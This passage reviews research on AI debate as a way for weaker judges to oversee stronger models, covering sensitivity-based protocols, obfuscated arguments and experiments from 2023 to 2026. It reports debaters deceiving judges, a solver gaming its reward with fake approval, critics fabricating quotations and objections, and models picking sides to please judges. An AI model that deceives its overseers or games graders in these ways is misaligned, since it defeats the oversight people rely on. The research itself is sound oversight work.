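The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is the ρ of prover-estimator debate in another form. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. If the blocks didn't overlap, ρ would simply be the largest number of them that fit side by side. Since they can overlap, each block *B* gets a weight *w*(*B*), and ρ is the answer to a *linear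 program*, a problem of maximising a sum under limits that are also sums:

- Maximise the total of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*.
- Every weight *w*(*B*) must be at least 0.
- For every subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* must add up to at most 1.

With 66 papers in favour, the best solution spreads the weight evenly over all the blocks of 17. Each paper reaches its limit of 1 when the total weight is 66/17, so ρ is about 3.9. With 50 in favour, each of those papers is a block by itself, and ρ is 50.

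Bob gets his probabilities from the *dual* of this linear program, a second linear program with the same optimal value. He assigns each subclaim *i* a number *t*(*i*) of at least 0, making the total as small as possible while the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest total is ρ, so he picks each subclaim with probability *t*(*i*)/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their numbers add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

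Bob needn't pick each subclaim with equal probability. Suppose a claim holds if A is true and at least one of B and C is true, and Alice says that all three are. The claim fails if A is false or if B and C are both false. If Bob picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, he has at least a one in two chance of picking a false subclaim when the claim is false, and ρ is 2 even though there are three subclaims.

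| Alice's answers | Subclaims, *q* | Sensitivity, ρ | Bob's lowest chance of picking a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers are in favour, and a majority is needed | 99 | about 3.9 | about 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers are in favour, and a majority is needed | 99 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and all must be | 99 | 99 | about 1% |
| A is true, and so are B and C, of which one is enough | 3 | 2 | 50% |
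| Both halves are true, and both must be | 2 | 2 | 50% |

When every subclaim has to be true, the argument is as fragile as an argument can be, because each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and ρ equals the number of subclaims.

### What a low sensitivity saves

In each round of a debate about a false claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another false claim, so over *d* levels he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. The tree has *q*^*d* leaves, where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. With five levels, 99 subclaims per claim and ρ = 4, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, and Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would catch a false claim with 99% probability. That is many debates for one question, but about two million times fewer than the number of leaves.

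Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know whether any of its parts is true. This removes several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Bob has a fixed procedure that works whatever Alice does, so each debater's honest strategy is best against every opponent, and neither has to commit first. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Alice also gains nothing from knowing where the flaw is if Bob doesn't, because she can't control his random choice. The calculation can be long when the aggregator is complicated, since *q* subclaims can form up to about 2^*q* blocks, but it takes one line for votes and for arguments where every subclaim must hold.

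These gains all require ρ to be smaller than *q*. In the formal-logic construction, each claim has two parts and holds only if both do, so ρ and *q* are both 2. After ten levels, ρ^*d* and *q*^*d* are both 1,024, and Bob does no better than he did by guessing. If the agreed limit on sensitivity is below 2, Alice loses in the first round, but an honest Alice defending a primality proof with two necessary steps loses then too. Barnes's objection also applies to the new protocol.

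Adding more evidence for each step doesn't solve this. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports its basic claims. Their construction, which goes back to John von Neumann, repeats parts of the argument and takes majority votes. But the construction predates the correction to the definition of stability, which now allows errors to be correlated in any way.

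Suppose an argument depends on all 30 of its steps, and each step is settled by a majority of three pieces of evidence. A liar can overturn the conclusion by falsifying two pieces of evidence for the same step. Independent mistakes would rarely fall on the same step, but a liar can put them there. Bob has to give each of the 90 pieces of evidence a weight of one half, so ρ rises from 30 to 45. The liar still has to corrupt only one step, and there is now more evidence to check.

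Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar kind of stability without a second debater. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human verdicts are wrong. If a computation is robust, a checker can question a single prover and test a random sample of verdicts. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against people's occasional mistakes, but the 30-step example shows why it may not protect against a liar who can choose where the errors go.

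Li and colleagues show that every robust computation has a low ρ, and that sampling evenly is a special case of Bob's odds. Sampling evenly can be wasteful. If Alice says 66 of 99 papers are in favour, a checker who sampled all 99 evenly would have a 17 in 99 chance (about 17%) of finding a false one, compared with Bob's 26%. The checker's chance is lower because a third of the draws would go to papers that Alice says are not in favour.

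### Why no other rules could do better in the same model

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box can improve on ρ^*d* by more than a constant factor. They make the checker's task as easy as they can by letting the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the entire tree of subclaims, and ask Alice anything, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. The judge and Bob can learn the truth about a leaf only by asking for a verdict on it, and the proof limits how many verdicts they can use. Bob's own predictions of human verdicts count toward that limit. A person might still have to answer only one question, as in doubly-efficient debate, but Bob would have had to do the rest of the checking.

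Suppose the true verdicts support the conclusion, every split in a tree with *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checkers obtain *m* verdicts. Then there is a sensitive block of leaves that the checkers have at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of checking. Reversing the verdicts on those leaves makes the conclusion false, but the checkers see a difference only if they check one of them, so they usually give the same answer. To be right at least 90% of the time with both the original and the reversed verdicts, they need at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* verdicts. For the ten-level argument built from formal logic, that means checking at least 820 of its 1,024 leaves.

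The result applies to a particular tree, so it doesn't rule out finding a more stable argument for the same answer. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question, but real arguments often use a fact more than once. If all the leaves depended on the same fact, one verdict would settle them all.

Relaxing the black-box assumption offers more room for improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults a black box, but they show that extra structure in the black box can help. If it is a *low-degree polynomial*, the checker needs only one query, because any two different functions of this kind disagree on most inputs. They present this as a first step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

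Human judgement has no such guarantee. The classical method for avoiding the black box would require reading the "code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues find implausible. Algebra can also make an argument stable but unusable. Irving pointed out to commenters that a debater could rewrite any problem over finite fields, number systems with finitely many elements, so that independent evidence would always be plentiful. The prover, Alice, might then be unable to answer the new subclaims, which is why prover-estimator debate requires her to know the answers to all the subclaims she uses.

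Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In their protocol, he ignores everything he knows about the subject and samples according to the structure of the argument. Their lower bound also assumes he can judge a leaf only by asking for a verdict. A debater who understands primality testing can judge a lemma without visiting every leaf beneath it, and Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could use this ability. None of the three protocols gives the judge a way to tell when a debater has that understanding.

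## Did the debates of 2023 to 2025 show obfuscated arguments?

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published a series of debate experiments, most with language models as debaters. None of the six main studies attributed a wrong verdict to an obfuscated argument. But in most of these debates, the two sides argued about a short story that the judge could not read. An honest debater can usually refute a false claim about a story by quoting a line from it, so the failure that Barnes and Christiano described was unlikely to occur.

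### Debates about a hidden story

Experimenters can make a judge weaker than the debaters in two ways. They can create an *information gap* by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters can read, or a *capability gap* by showing everyone the same question but using a less able model or person as the judge. Barnes and colleagues preferred physics puzzles to hidden texts, but most later researchers returned to hidden texts.

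These debates used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them old science-fiction stories that few judges would know. The judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the passage, and software marked every quotation that matched it exactly, so the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones.

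In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, as OpenAI had. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team. A turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for an assigned answer without an opponent.

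When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story in each round and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges who questioned a single GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time when they defended a wrong answer.

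*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training debaters based on Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the statement the judge preferred, and at the same time the judge was trained on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

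In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They also held a tournament between 20 debaters of different strength. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive.

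In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win two-turn debates. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points. They also tested *double consultancy*, in which the model argues for each answer without seeing the other side's case, and the judge reads both arguments.

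| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge's accuracy with debate | Judge's accuracy without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained to debate | Claude 2, trained to judge | 77.7% | 67.0% with the question alone |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% with the question alone |
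| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with the question alone |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained to debate | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | 77% | 68% with consultancy, 75% with double consultancy |

### Why the judges chose wrong answers

If obfuscated arguments had been common in these debates, they should have shown up among the judges' mistakes. Michael and colleagues labelled the roughly 24 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, and a debate could have several labels. The honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side in 38%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition in 29%, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. Only one of these debates was hard to follow even for an attentive judge.

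Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories for all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. Judging by the percentages they report, about 57 of these verdicts came from debates and the rest from consultancies. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater chose quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26%, the honest debater did not properly answer the opponent, and in 25% the judge was inattentive.

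Neither team had a label for an argument whose mistake the honest debater could not find. If such a debate had occurred, a researcher might have labeled it a failure to answer the opponent or a confusing debate. But the most common label is evidence against obfuscation in the debates it covers, because researchers could apply it only when they had found a better quotation in the story. In those debates, the refutation existed and was not hard to find.

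Two of Khan and colleagues' less common labels might describe obfuscated arguments. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. For example, if the reader has to infer a character's motive from many small scenes, a dishonest debater could propose another motive and offer a plausible reading of each scene. The honest debater might have no single line that rules it out. This resembles an obfuscated argument, but the labels describe how hard it was to convince the judge, not whether the honest debater knew which reading was wrong.

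Michael and colleagues also use the word "obfuscating", but to mean keeping evidence from the judge. They write that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant had obfuscated the relevant evidence, so the judge never saw an important passage. A dishonest consultant may know exactly where that passage is. Debate fixes this problem by adding an opponent who has read the story and can quote the passage. Adding an opponent doesn't fix an obfuscated argument, because the opponent can't find the mistake either.

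### Why a story leaves little room for a hidden flaw

Obfuscated arguments depend on what the debaters themselves can't work out. In the RSA-2048 debate, neither debater can tell which range contains a prime factor, and a better judge would not change that. When both debaters have read a story, they can check almost any claim about it. The stories in Michael and colleagues' debates averaged about 27,700 characters, roughly 111 times the longest passage a debater could quote in one turn, so an honest debater could search the whole story for a contradiction in a reasonable time.

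Hiding the story leaves the judge with less information than the debaters, but it does not make either debater's claims harder for the other to check. These experiments can therefore show whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. They provide much less evidence about the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, which are too hard for the debaters themselves to check.

The honest debater also needs little space to make a case. In one example from Khan and colleagues, a debater argues that a story's narrator does not see a character named Gorb as a hero, and quotes the narrator bluntly dismissing him. The narrator suspects that Gorb is an ordinary man posing as an alien to get a job. An opponent who claimed the reverse would have to explain away the quoted lines to a judge who could read them.

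Proving the right answer can take more than one quotation. Michael and colleagues left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quotation might have settled them. Still, the two debaters together revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is about 970 characters, or four quotations of the maximum length.

Honest debaters also avoided the situation in which obfuscated arguments do the most harm, because none of these experiments used recursion. The judge read everything both sides had written, so the honest debater never had to stake the debate on one branch of an argument without knowing whether it contained the mistake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the 2018 proposal, in which the judge decides only one part of the argument. They consider it useful to know that judges do well with full transcripts, but their experiments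 didn't test what happens when a debater has to choose a branch.

The debates were also short. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, about 450 per side, partly because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. The limit restricted how far a dishonest debater could spread out an error. In 450 words a debater can make perhaps two or three dozen claims, fewer than the honest physics trees of 2020 contained, and an opponent who has read the story can check them all. A short debate could still hide an error if its claims were as hard to check as a claim about the factors of RSA-2048, but claims about stories are easier to check.

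The experimenters also fixed the two answers in advance, and one was always right. An honest debater could win by supporting the right answer with good quotations, without finding a flaw in the opponent's case.

The results suggest that judges relied mostly on this kind of direct evidence. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate was only two percentage points more accurate than double consultancy, in which neither side answers the other. Judges were just as accurate after one turn, before anyone could reply, as after two. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that more rounds did not help. Their judges were also more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw arguments as well.

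This matters because an obfuscated argument wins by preventing the other side from refuting it. If refutation has little effect on the verdict, preventing it helps a debater little, and judge accuracy would barely change even if some debaters had done so.

### Questions with no hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, raised some of the same doubts about stories. They noted that extra rounds had not helped in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which suggested that pointing out an opponent's mistakes might give no advantage. They also thought that most of the benefit had come from checking quotations, and that human supervisors of very capable AI systems might not have such a tool.

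They ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. A fourth used images that everyone could see. The other five had no hidden material at all:

- logic puzzles
- school mathematics problems, with short computer programs as the answers
- graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics
- school and college exam questions on many subjects
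- questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods

Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of differing ability judged, one of them Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On the five text-only tasks without one, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had also tested a weaker judge, Claude 2, on exam questions debated by GPT-4, and it did no better than when it answered alone.

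These results are compatible with obfuscated arguments, because a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad will gain little from hearing them. They are also compatible with simpler explanations. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so the models have had little training in judging debates.

The tasks differ in how easily an argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. In the logic task, the question lists facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. The researchers made the wrong answer by taking the correct chain of reasoning and swapping "is" and "is not". A debater can find such an error by comparing each line with the stated facts.

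For the mathematics task, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 possible programs for each problem, and the researchers chose one that produced the right result and one that did not. The wrong program therefore contained a mistake the model had made itself, which may be less obvious than a swapped word, but neither program was written to hide an error. These were also school problems that take only a few steps, so an honest debater could work through them again to find where the program went wrong.

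The graduate-level science questions left the most room for obfuscated arguments, since even a strong model may be unable to check a step in an argument about quantum chemistry. But the honest debater also might not know the right answer to these questions. When Kenton and colleagues asked the debater model directly, it answered 84% of the questions in these five tasks correctly. In the other 16%, the honest debater was defending an answer that the same model would not have chosen. Khan and colleagues tried the same science questions with GPT-4, which answered fewer than 40% correctly, and its debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively for either answer.

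An honest debater who loses for this reason hasn't faced an obfuscated argument, because the definition requires both debaters to know that the dishonest side's conclusion is wrong. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from accuracy figures alone.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their best judge chose the wrong answer, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common falsehoods. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater had argued poorly. They noticed that the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. This is nearly the opposite of an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater found the mistake but the judge didn't use it.

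The 12 debates about common falsehoods failed for several reasons. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer. OpenAI's 2020 debates had a separate person to settle such questions of wording, but the 2024 debates did not. In two other debates the honest debater argued poorly, and in another two the judge was inattentive. One judge made a logical error, and one could not have decided without outside information.

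None of the 24 debates in the error analysis came from the science, exam or mathematics tasks. Debates on the science questions would have been the most useful to analyse, because they were the most likely to contain a mistake that neither debater could find.

### How well the debaters could hide an error

Obfuscated arguments also take some skill to build, and most of the models in these experiments had no practice and little reason to try.

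Khan and colleagues found that models often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. Developers had trained them with human feedback, which encourages honesty. On exam and mathematics questions, a model might concede or admit to the subtle errors it had put into its own solution. Changing the instructions did not stop this. Models defended wrong answers better in debates about stories, because a long text contains many lines that seem to support the wrong answer.

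Khan and colleagues therefore recommended stories for debate experiments. This made sense for getting models to argue both sides properly, but it excluded questions on which a dishonest debater would have to write a convincing flawed proof.

Their method of strengthening debaters also did little to reward hidden errors. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo chose among 16 drafts by rating how persuasive each was when paired with a fixed reply, which contained only the claim that the opponent was wrong. A draft that no opponent could refute therefore had no advantage over one that was merely persuasive on first reading. Radhakrishnan's training compared real statements from both sides, but neither debater could answer the other, so it didn't directly reward resistance to rebuttal either.

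Arnesen and colleagues came closer. They rewarded each statement according to how confident the judge was in that debater's answer at the end of the debate, after the opponent had replied. A model could therefore learn to write statements that are hard to refute, but it mainly learned to quote more. The fully trained debater used 96% more quoted words than it did at the start of this training. In a two-turn debate about a story, quoting more was probably the easiest way to win.

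The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study were more skilled, but the same uncertainty applies to them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have been so accurate partly because dishonest debaters overlooked better strategies. This would be hard to detect from the transcripts, because a researcher would have to invent the missing strategy, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

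A debater assigned the wrong answer may not believe it is wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure belief directly by asking four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other over three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

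Models won more often when they defended the view they had already expressed. This supports the idea behind debate that sincere arguments have an advantage. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments on the same question, it rated those against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Models also tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour, even when it conflicted with their stated view. If this carries over to factual questions, a debater may choose its answer to please the judge and defend it with arguments that look good.

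The experiment can't show whether those arguments hid errors, because its questions have no agreed right answer. Carro and colleagues therefore could not calculate how often the judge was right, and there is no false step for an opponent to find.

### What the researchers wrote about obfuscation

Only Michael and colleagues state that they looked back at their debates and did not see the problem, writing that they "don't observe obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in our setting". They add that OpenAI's debates, by contrast, used recursion and tricky questions and had no quotations that the judge could trust. They suggest that future studies with harder questions watch for obfuscated arguments.

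In the approach to debate that Anthropic and New York University were developing, a judge could leave a debate undecided if neither side had made a complete and convincing case. Radhakrishnan describes this rule as "meant to mitigate the obfuscated arguments problem". In the experiment, however, the judge always had to choose one of the two answers, so the results don't show whether the rule would work.

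Michael and colleagues relied on a similar safeguard. Their judges gave probabilities, so a judge who couldn't follow a debate could report 50%. But judges were sometimes overconfident. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95% after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. A dishonest argument that looked complete could therefore still make a judge confident in the wrong answer.

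Even with perfect judges, the safeguard would protect soundness but reduce completeness. Michael and colleagues mention a cautious version in which judges decide only when one side has positively proved its case. They accept that this would lose some of the power of the original proposal, which let a judge trust a claim because a capable opponent had failed to refute it.

Khan and colleagues cite Barnes's 2020 post among earlier work on debate, but they don't mention obfuscated arguments in their discussion of limitations. Kenton and colleagues suggest studying debate with cross-examination in future work, but they don't list obfuscation among their study's limitations. Carro and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments when they describe prover-estimator debate, but they don't test for them. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might still find "strategies that perplex the judge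 and draw out debates", and give obfuscated arguments as an example. Their own debates always ended after two turns, so debaters could not draw them out.

With the models available from 2023 to 2025, and with people who had practised competitive debating, the mistakes that researchers examined mostly had ordinary causes, such as a missed quotation, an inattentive judge or an ambiguous question. This is useful for anyone who wants debate to work on similar questions, but it doesn't show that obfuscated arguments are rare on harder ones, because researchers rarely gave debaters questions where such an argument could exist and never asked honest debaters whether they knew where the opponent's mistake was.

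The ordinary mistakes may also have hidden obfuscated arguments, which are rarer. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to miss less evidence as they become more skilled, and dishonest debaters to improve too. We can't tell from experiments with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro which side will gain more from better models, particularly on questions with no passage to quote.

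## What has happened in debates about mathematics and code?

In 2026, four research teams ran debates on competition mathematics, programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge could read everything the debaters could, so no debater could win by quoting a passage the judge couldn't see. These problems also take many steps to solve, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong, so arguments about them have more places to hide a mistake than arguments about a short story.

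The teams used similar games. One model, the *solver*, writes a solution. Another, the *critic*, reads it and usually argues that it is wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the final answer is correct. In most of these experiments, the teams did not tell the solver to defend a wrong answer, so the mistakes in its wrong solutions were its own, and it might not have detected them.

### Training with a critic

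In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied models whose training reward comes from another AI model instead of a person. Such models often learn *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school contest. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve 66.7% of unseen problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

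Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with three different sources of reward. In the first, a judge working alone gave eight separate verdicts on each answer, and the solver's reward was the share that accepted it. In the second, which used debate, a critic wrote an objection before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that went against the solver. The same model played solver and critic. In the third, included for comparison, the reward came from the true answers.

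| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Kenton and colleagues consider the period after the peak more important. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add fake approval from other participants, which appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

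The result comes from three training runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the true answers. The debate runs learned more slowly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. This slower learning might explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

In one transcript, a critic did what debate's designers hoped for and found the wrong assumption behind an incorrect solution. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums. The solver worked out a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed that the sum could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no three positive numbers reach that limit. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. The correct answer is about 15.97, so the solver's answer was off by less than 1%.

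### How critics hacked the judge

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues then penalised the critic for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

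Even with the limit, critics used some bad arguments. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did. This happened whether the critic was told to confirm correct solutions or to look for the strongest evidence against them, because it earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution. Trained critics pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of the problem. These quibbles occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe critics using emphatic formatting and demanding that the judge find a fatal flaw.

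They tolerate some of this. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. But they worry that limiting the critic's words could exclude substantive objections and let subtle flaws through.

The problem was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the replies were often as overheated as the critiques. The solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique.

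Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller training experiment from July 2026. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and its judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The solver's accuracy on unseen problems rose during training and ended up between the results from one-sided argument and from training on true answers.

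However, the judge became less reliable. In a four-turn version, it increasingly rejected correct solutions after about the first 50 training steps. The transcripts showed critics harshly attacking every solution, right or wrong, and exploiting having the last word. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge. The team ran only one random seed and put more effort into the debate prompts than the prompts for the one-sided comparison, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in the critic's behaviour.

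A solver can improve even while its judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a harsh judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 48 of its 100 verdicts are right, but a correct solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A judge that accepts everything would be right 70 times out of 100, but the solver would learn nothing from it because correct and wrong solutions would earn the same reward.

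### Why this is judge hacking and not obfuscation

A critic that invents a flaw in a correct solution wins because the judge makes a mistake, which a more careful judge would avoid by checking the disputed step. More care would not expose an obfuscated argument, because nearly every step the judge might see is correct.

False objections and obfuscated arguments also give the honest side different tasks. An honest solver facing a false objection can reply that the step is correct, if the rules allow a reply. With an obfuscated argument, the honest side is the critic, who knows that the answer is wrong but can't point to a specific mistake.

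Accuracy figures only show whether the verdict matched the truth. Either problem can cause either kind of wrong verdict:

| Wrong verdict | Through judge hacking | Through obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts a wrong solution | The solver's presentation sways the judge, even if the critic names the mistake | The critic knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the mistake |
| The judge rejects a correct solution | The critic's false objection sways the judge | The critic says that there is a mistake somewhere, and the solver can't show that the critic would have found it |

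The last case would be easy to confuse with the July experiment. A judge that has learned that long arguments can hide mistakes might sensibly start rejecting them, including correct ones, and would then reject more and more correct solutions. The transcripts from the July experiment suggest judge hacking instead, because they show critics making strong, false claims that the solutions were inadequate.

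If a wrong solution survives a critique limited to 50 words, a third possibility is that the critic knew exactly where the mistake was but lacked the space to explain it.

### Flaws that critics missed

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used models without further training. Two of the three work at Palaestra Research, which studies AI debate. The critic could agree with the solver, and both could win or both could lose. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the project, adds mathematics to the programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each of its eight combinations of task and models, a stronger model debated and a weaker one from the same family judged.

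The scores below are *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
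| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

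Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations. In mathematics, some of that advantage arose because consultancy made judges less accurate. Hearing the solver defend its own answer made them too willing to agree, and two of the three judges did at least as well reading the solution alone as with consultancy. Later rounds of debate added nothing, since a judge who saw only the solution and one critique did about as well as a judge who read the whole exchange.

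Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Their earlier paper suggests, more precisely, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did not do this checking reliably. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of consultancies but in only 16–31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

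A strong judge also gains less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was as able as the debaters, debate's advantage on programming problems fell from 0.140 to 0.033. They caution that the five combinations they tested are too few to establish a general rule.

When debate helped in that paper, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. When critics erred, they usually endorsed a wrong solution and rarely invented an objection. These missed flaws don't fit the definition of an obfuscated argument, because a critic that endorses a wrong answer hasn't detected that it is wrong.

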